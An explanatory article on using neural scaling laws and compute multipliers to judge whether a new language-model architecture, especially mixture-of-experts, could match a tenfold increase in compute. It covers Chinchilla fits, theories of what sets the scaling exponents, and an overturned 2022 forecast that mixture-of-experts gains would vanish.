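# Using scaling laws to judge whether a new AI architecture could yield another tenfold gain

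## How a scaling law scores a new architecture

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its architecture specifies which operations it applies to each token, in what order, and how those operations use the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Almost every large model today is a version of the transformer, a design from 2017. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of computation, and developers have improved their models in large part by using more of it.

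Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how far a model's error falls as its size, training data or training compute grows. Developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat, and can also use them to score a new architecture. If a new design reaches a certain error with a given amount of compute, the law fitted to the old design estimates how much compute the old design would have needed to reach the same error. If the old design would have needed ten times as much, the change of architecture has reduced error as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. Whether any foreseeable change could do that is an open question. The usual candidate is the mixture-of-experts model, which splits parts of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token.

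### Loss and training compute

The error here is the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^-2, or about 14 percent; at a loss of 1.9, about 15 percent. Because text is not fully predictable, even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, or floor.

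Compute comes in FLOPs, floating-point operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the estimate of training cost that most later work uses. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, and for a run of D tokens

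C ≈ 6ND.

The estimate leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. That part is small when the network is wide compared with its context, and the estimate is good enough for planning. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

### From many small models to one formula

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss follows a power law in each of parameters (exponent 0.076), data (0.095) and compute (0.050), provided the other two do not limit performance. In a power law, each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor, which was 0.95 for parameters. From these fits they concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models, with parameter count growing as compute to the power 0.73,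 but this allocation later proved wrong. Their formulas also did not include a minimum loss, although they noted that the curves would have to flatten before reaching zero.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, took up the question of how to split a fixed budget between size and data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split by three methods. One method took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. Another fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each, which produced a valley with a visible bottom. The last method fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

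L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

Here E is the irreducible loss. The term a/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and b/D^β is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. All three methods led to roughly the same advice, which is to grow the model and the data in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the advice with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters to the earlier Gopher's 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained with as much compute as Gopher but on more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark.

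But the published values of the five fitted numbers were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. The published fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The 2024 refit gives about 20, with E = 1.817, a = 482, b = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

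### The compute-optimal law

To compare architectures by compute alone, one has to get rid of N and D. Fix a budget C, so that D = C/(6N). A larger model now means fewer tokens: the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where a small shift in either direction gains nothing, and calculus puts that point where

α · a/N^α = β · b/D^β.

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives an optimal model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and an optimal amount of data that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). With α and β nearly equal, both powers are close to one half, which is the equal-proportions rule. Substituting the two optima back into the formula makes both penalties fall as the same power of compute, so they merge into one term:

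L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(-γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β).

C0 is an arbitrary reference budget, and A is the reducible loss (the loss above the floor) at that budget. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent γ sets how steeply it falls. A model on this curve is compute-optimal, meaning that no other split of its budget would have given a lower loss.

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives γ ≈ 0.178. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the best model has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, which is very close to Chinchilla. Its predicted loss is 1.974, of which 1.817 is floor and only 0.157 is reducible. Ten times more compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^-0.178, or 0.66, which lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats, to 1.921.

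Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in benchmark scores. By the same formula, Gopher's split of parameters and data gives a loss only about 0.025 nats above Chinchilla's, yet on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6. (The two models also differed somewhat in optimizer, tokenizer and data mix, so the split doesn't explain the whole gap.) A model with a good split would have matched Gopher's loss with about half the FLOPs. The training recipe alone can therefore account for a factor of two in compute, so a fair comparison gives each architecture its own compute-optimal recipe.

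### The compute multiplier

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines the compute multiplier as the compute the old architecture needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new one needs, with both amounts read off the architectures' fitted scaling laws. A multiplier of 1.25 means that the old architecture needs 25 percent more compute to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this a compute-equivalent gain and insists on treating it as a function of the compute budget, not as a single number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, multiplies the gain by the actual training compute and calls the product effective compute.

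If architectures share the same loss floor, each one's scaling law is a straight line with slope -γ on a graph of log reducible loss against log compute. The compute multiplier is the horizontal gap between two lines. A better constant shifts the line without changing its slope, so the gap is the same everywhere, whereas a better exponent makes the line steeper, so the gap widens as compute increases.

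The algebra is short. Let the old architecture have constant A and exponent γ, and the new one A' and γ'. Setting their reducible losses equal and solving for the ratio of budgets gives the multiplier at an old-architecture budget of C:

M(C) = (A/A')^(1/γ') · (C/C0)^(1 - γ/γ').

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is (A/A')^(1/γ) at every budget. Because γ is small, modest improvements in loss translate into large savings of compute. With γ = 0.178, a 10 percent cut in reducible loss gives a multiplier of 1.8, and a tenfold multiplier requires a cut of about a third. Chu, Pai and Ma prove the general version in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), starting from L(N, D). They show that when two architectures share the floor and the exponents α and β, the multiplier is the same at every loss. It is the product of two factors,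 one from using fewer FLOPs per token and the other from improving the coefficients a and b. Their own design, which extends the mixture-of-experts idea to attention, needed 1.13 to 1.29 times less compute than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model at four sizes, with no trend across the sizes. The two fitted exponents agreed to three digits.

The other pure case is a tie at C0. Then A = A', the first factor is 1, and

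M(C) = (C/C0)^(1 - γ/γ').

Suppose a laboratory tests a new architecture at 10^20 FLOPs, finds that it performs exactly as well as the old one, and wants to predict the multiplier at 10^25, five orders of magnitude higher. For that multiplier to be ten, 1 - γ/γ' must equal one fifth, so γ' must be 1.25 times γ. If γ' is 11 percent higher than γ, the multiplier is about three. The table shows other cases.

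| New exponent compared with old | Multiplier after 1 order of magnitude | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 11% higher | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 25% higher | 1.6 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 50% higher | 2.2 | 10 | 46 |

These figures are based on the old architecture's budget. If we use the new architecture's budget instead, the gains are a little larger, and a 20 percent higher exponent is enough for a tenfold gain after the budget grows by five orders of magnitude.

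A real improvement can combine a constant gain with a higher exponent. Chen and colleagues tested a transformer that gains extra layers partway through training, and its multiplier was 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.55 at 10^20. By the formula above, that rise corresponds to an exponent about 4 percent higher than the ordinary transformer's, on top of a constant gain. If the slope difference held for another five orders of magnitude, it would raise the multiplier by a further factor of about 1.5. Such a scale-dependent improvement is valuable but still far short of tenfold.

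### What can distort the score

Small differences in exponent have large effects over five orders of magnitude, so they need careful measurement, and exponents from separate studies are not comparable. Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.093 for their transformers. They cite another careful study that found 0.092 to 0.106, and put the figure from Hoffmann and colleagues at 0.154. All of these are ordinary transformers, but the tokenizers and data differ, and the resulting spread of more than 60 percent is far larger than the 25 percent that would make an architecture revolutionary. Architectures can be compared by their exponents only when these are measured on the same data, with the same tokenizer and fitting procedure.

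Poor tuning can also distort the comparison. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their variants with the learning rates and other settings that suited the standard transformer, its advantage in scaling exponent disappeared. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and tune the baseline too little, which makes the new architecture look better than it is.

The worked example assumed that both architectures have the same floor, and there is a good argument for this. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* that the floor is the inherent unpredictability of the text, which cannot depend on the network being trained. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted the floor once, on the standard transformer, and reused it for every variant. Chu and colleagues fitted a separate floor for each architecture and got a lower one for their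 own. They point out that a lower floor by itself makes the multiplier grow with scale.

A small difference in the loss floor, E, can greatly change the multiplier at large scale. If two architectures had the same constant and exponent but the new one's floor were 0.03 nats lower, the multiplier would be about 1.15 at 5.76 × 10^18 FLOPs and about 2.7 at 5.76 × 10^23, using the figures of Besiroglu and colleagues. But 0.03 is also the standard error of the floor in their fit to 240 models. A growing multiplier in an extrapolation may therefore reflect a real difference in slope, or it may come from uncertainty in E that was too small to detect at the scale of the experiment. A multiplier measured directly at two or three compute budgets is better evidence than one extrapolated far beyond the data.

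Finally, the score depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. The series improves by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced. But its advantage over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays constant at a factor of two. A large and growing multiplier over an obsolete baseline therefore does not by itself show progress over current practice.

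### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector of numbers, usually to four times its width, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the vector back. Feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's parameters and use most of its FLOPs, so they are the natural place to save compute.

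A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces a block's single feed-forward layer with many, called experts. For each token's vector, a small component called the router computes one score per expert. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores, so the next token may go to quite different experts. Each chosen expert processes the vector as an ordinary feed-forward layer would. The layer then converts the chosen experts' scores into weights, adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the token's vector, and passes the result to the next block. The router trains along with the rest of the model.

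A mixture-of-experts model can store many more parameters with little increase in the computation per token. Its total parameters are all those held in memory, and its active parameters are those used to process a given token. In a block of width 4,096, attention has about 67 million parameters and the feed-forward layer 134 million, for 201 million in all. If 64 experts of the same size replace the feed-forward layer and each token goes to one of them, the block stores about 8.7 billion parameters, 43 times as many, while the active parameters stay at 201 million, apart from a small router. Training compute depends on the active count, so the N in C ≈ 6ND becomes the number of active parameters, and the FLOPs per token hardly change. Sparsity is the share of the model that a token doesn't use, which some researchers measure in experts and others in parameters.

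Experts can be narrower than the layer they replace. Krajewski and colleagues define granularity as the width of a standard feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At a granularity of 8, the block above would have 512 experts, each an eighth as wide, and would send every token to eight of them. The active and total parameter counts would stay the same, but the router would choose from about 10^17 possible sets of eight experts instead of 64 single experts. The number of experts is the granularity times the expansion rate, which is the number of parameters in the MoE layer divided by the number in the standard feed-forward layer. The comparison model that Chu and colleagues used has 24 experts and sends each token to three, so its granularity is 3 and its expansion rate is 8.

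The router has to score every expert, so it needs more computation when the experts are finer and more numerous. When Krajewski and colleagues tested one small model, a granularity of 8 gave the lowest loss for a given training time, and at 16 the extra routing computation cancelled the benefit. In another small model, the loss itself got worse at a granularity of 64.

### Two meanings of another order of magnitude

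A tenfold gain from a new architecture can mean a compute multiplier of ten, where a run of 10^24 FLOPs gives the result that used to take 10^25. Scaling laws can be used to estimate this multiplier directly. Estimates for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models range widely. Krajewski and colleagues project that a compute-optimal MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOPs matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the factor passes 40 beyond 10^25 FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of about 2, based on the literature.

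A tenfold gain can also mean that a model or a training run ten times larger than today's becomes practical and worth having. For dense models, compute-optimal training grows the data along with the model, so ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues project 1.27 × 10^26 FLOPs and 21 trillion tokens for a model of one trillion parameters, and 1.30 × 10^28 FLOPs and 216 trillion tokens for one of ten trillion. An MoE model can store ten times more parameters at almost the same compute per token, but it needs more memory, which is partly why Krajewski and colleagues left the expansion rate out of their formula. More experts usually lower the loss, but how many a developer can use depends on the hardware, not on FLOPs.

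An innovation can matter a great deal in this second sense and score nothing in the first, as examples from Gundlach and colleagues show. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on a chip, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOPs. Methods for spreading one model over many chips make large runs feasible. Some forms of normalization keep training stable but barely move the loss at a given budget. All of these have a compute multiplier close to 1, but developers would struggle to carry out the largest runs without such techniques.

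A larger run can be practical without being useful, and whether a new architecture makes it more useful depends on whether it improves the scaling law's constant or its exponent. By Besiroglu and colleagues' figures, going from Gopher's compute budget to ten times as much lowers the loss by 0.053 nats, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.035. Each further increase brings two thirds of the reduction before it. A better constant lowers the loss at every budget but leaves that ratio unchanged. With an exponent 25 percent higher, each tenfold increase would remove 40 percent of the remaining reducible loss, up from 34 percent with the old architecture. Only a better exponent therefore strengthens the case for the larger run, unless the benefit lies in something the loss does not measure.

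Most of the published evidence concerns the first meaning. A university group can train two families of small models, count the FLOPs and compare the losses. Only a few companies can test whether a run ten times larger than any so far would work and pay for itself.

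## What theory says about whether architecture can change the slope

Whether a new architecture's advantage can keep growing with scale depends largely on what determines the scaling law's exponent. If the exponent comes from something all language models share, new designs can improve only the constant. Theorists disagree about where the exponent comes from. The most explicit argument that architecture can't change it dates from June 2026.

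### The universality hypothesis

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that today's language models form a universality class. Physicists use the term for systems that differ in detail but follow power laws with the same exponents. On this hypothesis, changes of data or architecture alter the constants of the scaling law and leave its exponents alone. The loss is a sum of separate terms:

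L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ.

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The width m is the length of the vector that represents a token, ℓ is the number of layers, and E is the floor. Each exponent has a separate explanation, and Liu and Gore co-authored all the papers that propose these explanations.

The one-third power of training time comes from softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. To produce a sharply peaked distribution, softmax needs scores that lie far apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trained a one-layer softmax model to imitate a fixed model with very widely spread scores. The student soon found the right direction for its weights and then mainly had to increase s, the spread of its own scores. At that stage most of the remaining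 loss comes from inputs where the two leading candidates are nearly tied. A student with spread s cannot clearly separate candidates closer than about 1/s, so the loss falls as 1/s and its gradient as 1/s². Gradient descent then gives

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(-1/3).

The derivation assumes that s is large but still well below its target. That range is narrow in the output layer of a language model. The peaked regime starts at about 4.6, and Liu and colleagues estimate from the entropy of text that the target is at least 6.9.

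A later explanation focuses on attention, which uses softmax to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Late in training, the scores in some attention heads were still growing at close to the one-third power, while those in the output layer were not. They also trained a small model to match a teacher's raw scores, which removes the output softmax from the loss, and the one-third tail remained. The earlier paper had suggested that a model might escape the law by no longer predicting over its whole vocabulary at once. But according to the later one, a single softmax that has to become peaked, anywhere in the network, is enough to hold the loss to the one-third rate, which makes the law harder to escape.

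The width term comes from superposition. A model has to represent far more words and concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions representing them overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) shows that when many unit vectors share m dimensions, their squared overlaps are about 1/m, and the loss from the resulting interference falls as 1/m. In the paper's toy model, this held for a wide range of feature frequencies. When a few features were much more common than the rest, the exponent rose above 1 and depended on the data.

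*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways a network might use its depth, ℓ. If the layers follow a smooth path in small steps, a well-trained network's loss should fall as 1/ℓ³. If they all make similar estimates with independent errors, averaging reduces the squared error as 1/ℓ. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed 99.6 percent of tokens by similar small amounts. Successive changes were almost uncorrelated, which fits averaging better than a smooth path.

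### From three terms to one compute exponent

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number N, the sum c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term, which means m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). The best models therefore keep the same proportions as they grow. Width and depth both increase as N^(1/3), and their two terms merge into one. If training time is also proportional to the number of tokens D, then

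L = E + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3).

This is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with both exponents, α and β, equal to one third, so the compute exponent γ = αβ/(α+β) is one sixth. Increasing compute tenfold therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 0.68.

The conversion from training time τ to data D is approximate because larger runs tend to use larger batches. D can therefore grow somewhat faster than τ, which would put the data exponent a little below one third.

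If the exponents are fixed and a layer of given width costs the same in both designs, the multiplier at any budget is

(c_D/c_D′)³ · (c_m/c_m′)² · (c_ℓ/c_ℓ′),

where the primes mark the new architecture. The three coefficients are worth very different amounts. A tenfold gain requires c_D to fall by 54 percent, or c_m by 68 percent, or c_ℓ by 90 percent. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models and models that reuse their layers to keep the exponents, provided the underlying mechanisms are unchanged, and to act mainly on c_ℓ. That is the coefficient with the least effect on compute.

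### How closely the fits pin down the exponents

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to Pythia, to the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, and to Farseer, a separately designed family with 404 published runs. They fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients. As a check, they also ran fits in which the exponents could vary. The table gives the results of those fits, along with a similar one from Liu and colleagues' earlier study of depth.

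| Models | Width (theory: 1) | Depth (theory: 1) | Model size (theory: 0.333) | Data or training time (theory: 0.333) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | – | – | – | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, February 2026 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, June 2026 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The evidence on training time is the strongest. Once Liu and Gore subtract each Pythia model's final loss, the curves for all sizes coincide. The evidence on width and depth is weaker. For Pythia, both coefficients and the floor are estimated from the final losses of only six models, and Liu and Gore call this part less conclusive. The Farseer data can't separate the effects of width and depth, because the models always widen and deepen in proportion.

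These estimates are near the theoretical values, but several are off by two or three standard errors. The two Chinchilla fits used mostly the same runs, yet their data exponents differ by 0.04, four times the stated error of either. The choice of runs and fitting method evidently affects the exponent more than statistical error does.

A good fit with fixed exponents doesn't exclude slightly different ones, because changes to the floor and the constant can compensate. For Chinchilla's compute-optimal points, a curve with an exponent of one sixth accounts for 99.95 percent of the variation in loss (R² = 0.9995). But raising the exponent by 11 percent, raising the floor by about 0.08 nats and adjusting the constant gives a curve that stays within 0.01 nats of the first from 2.5 × 10^18 to 5.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, the whole range of the data. The seven points also aren't an independent test, since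 Liu and Gore located each of them with a formula that already assumed the one-third exponents.

An 11 percent difference in the compute exponent matters because it amounts to a multiplier of about three over five orders of magnitude. Two existing fits differ by that much. The free Farseer fit implies an exponent of 0.161 and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies 0.178, with one sixth in between. Chen and colleagues' growing transformer implies an advantage of roughly 4 percent, which is smaller than the difference between the two fits.

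To test universality, researchers would have to train two architectures on the same data, vary width and depth independently, record the learning rates, and estimate the exponents from the results instead of fixing them in advance. A difference between the two architectures' exponents that persisted across repeated runs would count against universality, and agreement to within 1 or 2 percent would support it.

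### Exponents inherited from the data

The older and more common view is that loss follows a power law because the frequencies of features in language do. Suppose the i-th most common feature of text (a word, a fact, a grammatical pattern) occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(-p), and a model learns the most common features first. If it has room for m features, its loss is the total frequency of the rest, which falls as m^(-(p-1)). With p = 1.2, loss falls as m^(-0.2). Liu and colleagues reproduced this result in their toy model of superposition, using settings that made it store only the most frequent features, without overlap.

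Versions of the theory differ on whether architecture can change the exponent. Some treat the network as approximating a smooth function on a d-dimensional surface within the data. In these, the exponent depends only on the data, so no change of architecture can improve it. In others, built on linear networks, the exponent depends on both the data's power law and design features such as the number of layers, so architecture can change it.

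Data-based theories do not fully match the exponents measured in large models. Liu and Gore cite a calculation, based on the statistics of language, that predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. This agrees with early training, but later the loss falls faster, with an exponent near one third. They suggest both theories may be right, with the data setting the slope until the model's distributions become peaked.

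A direct test would train one architecture on texts with different statistics. Data-based theories predict that the slope would change, while universality predicts that only the constants would. Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer all had slopes near one third despite their different training data. This is weak evidence for universality, because large collections of ordinary text may have much the same statistics.

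### Changes that would move the slope

At least in small models, changing the type of attention switches a model between the two regimes. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, compared softmax attention with linear attention, which weights tokens by their raw scores. Each model saw a series of labelled examples and had to predict the label of a new one. When the answer was the label of the matching example, one softmax layer solved the task, whereas linear attention improved with depth at a rate that depended on the data. When the task was harder and the answer was the average of the two closest examples' labels, linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, with a loss of about 23 on one type of data. With softmax the floor was about 1.3, and the loss approached it as 1/depth for every type of data tested.

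So the depth exponent depends on architecture, although in this case removing softmax made the model worse. Peng and colleagues caution that their models leave out much of a real transformer and that the mechanism may not dominate in large models.

Liu and colleagues regard averaging over similar layers as an inefficient use of depth and suggest looking for designs in which later layers build on the results of earlier ones. The universality formula gives an estimate of how much such a design would help. The table shows the compute exponent that results from changing one or two terms in the formula, assuming, as before, that the architectures start at the same loss and have the same loss floor.

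| Change | Compute exponent | Rise over one sixth | Multiplier after 5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth term falls as 1/ℓ³ | 3/16 | 12.5% | 3.6 |
| Depth term disappears | 1/5 | 20% | 6.8 |
| Training-time exponent rises to 1/2 | 1/5 | 20% | 6.8 |
| Depth term disappears and time exponent rises to 1/2 | 1/4 | 50% | 46 |

Even if a network lost nothing to limited depth, the width and training-time terms would still keep its gain below tenfold at that distance, unless its constants were also better.

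Changing how a network learns can also change the exponent. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) compares networks whose internal features stay fixed during training with networks whose features adapt. Let h measure how well a task matches the patterns the untrained network would learn fastest, so a low h means a hard task. With fixed features, the loss falls with training time t as t^(-h). If the features adapt and h is below 1, the exponent rises from h to 2h/(1+h). For h = 0.5 this is an increase from 0.5 to 0.67, and for very hard tasks the exponent almost doubles. For easy tasks, with h above 1, the exponent does not change.

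The gain in the compute exponent is smaller, because feature learning doesn't change the model-size exponent. In the model, if h = 0.5 and the strength of the k-th feature falls as k^(-1.5), the compute exponent rises from 0.30 to 0.35, about 18 percent. Experiments with image classifiers and with networks fitting functions on a circle supported the theory. It would be refuted if networks that learn features had the same exponent on hard tasks as networks with fixed features.

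This shows that an exponent can change while the data stay the same, but it is not evidence that transformers could improve further in the same way. Transformers already learn features, so their current slope includes any gain from doing so. The theory also uses a two-layer linear network trained on squared error, with no softmax and no routing between experts.

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, tries to say more generally when two systems should have different slopes. Wang distinguishes four channels:

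- **Support:** the architecture affects which patterns a model can represent at all, and at what cost.
- **Training priority:** the training method affects the order in which the model learns them.
- **Interference:** patterns that share the same space can disturb one another.
- **Resource path:** the slope depends on how data, compute and model size grow together, so a change in the experimental design can look like a change in the model.

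Wang analyzes the order in which a model learns patterns. Suppose the j-th most important pattern contributes an error proportional to j^(-b), and a model with capacity N has learned the first N^ρ patterns but not the next one, though it may have learned others further down the list. Wang proves that the scaling exponent can then lie anywhere from ρ(b-1) to the smaller of b-1 and ρb. With b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the range is 0.15 to 0.40.

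The studies Wang collects had mixed results. Building physical symmetries into networks that predict the forces between atoms changed their exponents. Convolutional networks scaled faster than transformers on artificial languages with a hierarchical grammar, apparently because their structure matches the grammar. Other studies changed the optimizer or other parts of the system and found much the same exponents with different constants. Most examples of a better slope come from tasks whose structure the designer knew and could build in, and it's less obvious what the equivalent would be for general text.

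Wang's framework cannot yet predict the slope of any language model, because nobody knows the model's ρ. Wang proposes to measure how quickly two systems acquire the important patterns in each of two tasks, and to use this to predict which system will have the steeper loss curve. The strongest result would be a reversal, with one system steeper on the first task and the other on the second. It would count against the theory if the acquisition rates clearly differed but the slopes did not, or if the slopes came out in the opposite order to the one predicted.

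### Bounds for mixture-of-experts models

Liu and colleagues expect mixture-of-experts models to keep the one-third time exponent, because the router adds another softmax that may become a bottleneck. But they tested only dense models, and the fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer include no sparse ones.

Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, treats sparse models directly. The analysis assumes that the data lie on a surface of d dimensions and that the function to be learned has smoothness r. For a model with K experts per layer, of which each token uses k, the expected squared error is at most about

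N_act^(-2r/d) + N_act/D + ℓTk·log(eK/k)/D,

leaving out constants and slowly varying factors. N_act is the number of active parameters, D the number of training samples, T the length of the text and e the base of natural logarithms. The first term is the error of the best model of that size, and the second is the cost of estimating its parameters from limited data. The third comes from the number of ways in which the router could assign tokens to experts.

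If compute is proportional to N_act times D and the routing term is small, the bound falls as C^(-r/(r+d)) when the budget is split optimally between N_act and D. The exponent doesn't depend on K or k, so a mixture-of-experts model has the same guaranteed slope as a dense one when size is measured in active parameters.

The bound also gives an optimal number of active experts. With P for the parameters of one expert, summed over the layers, it is roughly

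k* ≈ [D/(P + ℓT·log(eK/k*))]^(d/(2r+d)),

up to a maximum of K. More data justifies more active experts, while the total number of experts enters only through a logarithm.

But this is an upper limit on the error, so a real model can do better. Showing that experts cannot steepen the slope would require a matching lower limit, which Zoubeirou a Mayaki leaves to future work. The paper's experiments show how loose the bound can be. When the pool held up to eight times as many experts as each token used, the loss rose with the routing term, as the theory suggests. With larger pools, the loss fell as the term rose. With four experts per token, increasing the pool from 16 to 64 raised k·log(eK/k) by 58 percent, yet the loss fell from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this to experts specializing, which the worst-case analysis does not account for.

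The models were small, and the data-scaling runs used at most 800,000 tokens, so these experiments cannot show whether specialization improves the constant or the exponent. Finding out requires measuring the multiplier over a dense model at several widely spaced budgets. Krajewski and colleagues project growth in this multiplier that corresponds to an exponent only about 6 percent higher than the dense model's. The fits behind the universality hypothesis are not precise enough to rule out a difference that small.

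## The forecast that mixture-of-experts gains would fade, and how it was overturned

In February 2022 a team mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, predicted that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models would shrink as models grew and eventually vanish. In 2024 a group based mainly in Warsaw predicted that the advantage would keep growing. Developers have since adopted mixture-of-experts widely for large language models, and the 2022 forecast is the clearest case of researchers misjudging an architecture by extrapolation. But the 2024 forecast extrapolated much further beyond its own data, and its numbers are not very reliable either.

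### 168 models, one training length

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, each on 130 billion tokens. They started from dense transformers with 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters and replaced every second feed-forward layer with a set of experts, each the same size as the original layer. They varied the number of experts from 2 to 512 in powers of two and sent each token to a single expert. The largest models had about 200 billion parameters in total.

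A router either sends a token to an expert or doesn't, so routers are hard to train with the usual gradient methods. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three kinds of routing. In S-BASE, a learned router scores the experts, and a balancing step then spreads the tokens evenly among them. In RL-R, the router is trained by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Hash routing involves no learning. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to choose the expert.

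### Building the law term by term

Let N be the number of active parameters and K the number of experts. For dense models, Clark and colleagues used a power law like that of Kaplan and colleagues, which is a straight line in logarithms (base 10 here):

log L = d + a log N.

Their dense models gave an exponent of 0.078, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076. The simplest way to include experts is to assume that they follow a power law of their own:

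log L = d + a log N + b log K.

This version is separable, meaning that doubling the number of experts lowers the loss by the same percentage in a small model as in a large one. It fitted badly, predicting too low a loss for large models with many experts, and some of its predictions were off by more than 0.2 nats.

Fitting each model size separately showed why. The table gives the slope of log loss against log K at the smallest and largest sizes, and the size at which the final law predicts a slope of zero.

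| Routing method | Slope at 15 million parameters | Slope at 1.3 billion | Size at which the benefit vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-BASE | -0.035 | -0.019 | 937 billion |
| RL-R | -0.033 | -0.016 | 85 billion |
| Hash | -0.031 | -0.015 | 83 billion |

With S-BASE, doubling the number of experts cut the loss by 2.4 percent in the smallest model but by only 1.3 percent in the largest. In between, the slope changed roughly in proportion to log N, so Clark and colleagues added a term for the interaction:

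log L = d + a log N + b log K + c log N log K.

The typical error on models held out of the fit, measured in log loss, fell from 0.008 or 0.009 to about 0.006.

The last step allows for saturation. Very large numbers of experts helped less than a power law implies, so the final law replaces K with an adjusted count K̂:

1/K̂ = 1/(K - 1 + s) + 1/K_max.

The constant s sets the adjusted count for a dense model, and K_max is the maximum adjusted count. In the S-BASE fit, K_max is 314, so 128 experts count as 91 and 512 count as 195. Adjusting the count improved the fit only slightly, but it matters for the forecast.

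### Where the benefit reaches zero

At a fixed model size, the terms that contain the number of experts add up to

(b + c log N) log K̂.

The bracket is the slope in the table. Since b is negative and c is positive, it moves towards zero as N grows, and gets there when b + c log N = 0, so

N = 10^(-b/c).

For S-BASE, the published coefficients are b = -0.108 and c = 0.009. The exponent is therefore 12, so the gain from experts vanishes at 10^12 (one trillion) parameters, or at 937 billion if the coefficients are not rounded. Under the law, adding experts to a larger model would make it worse.

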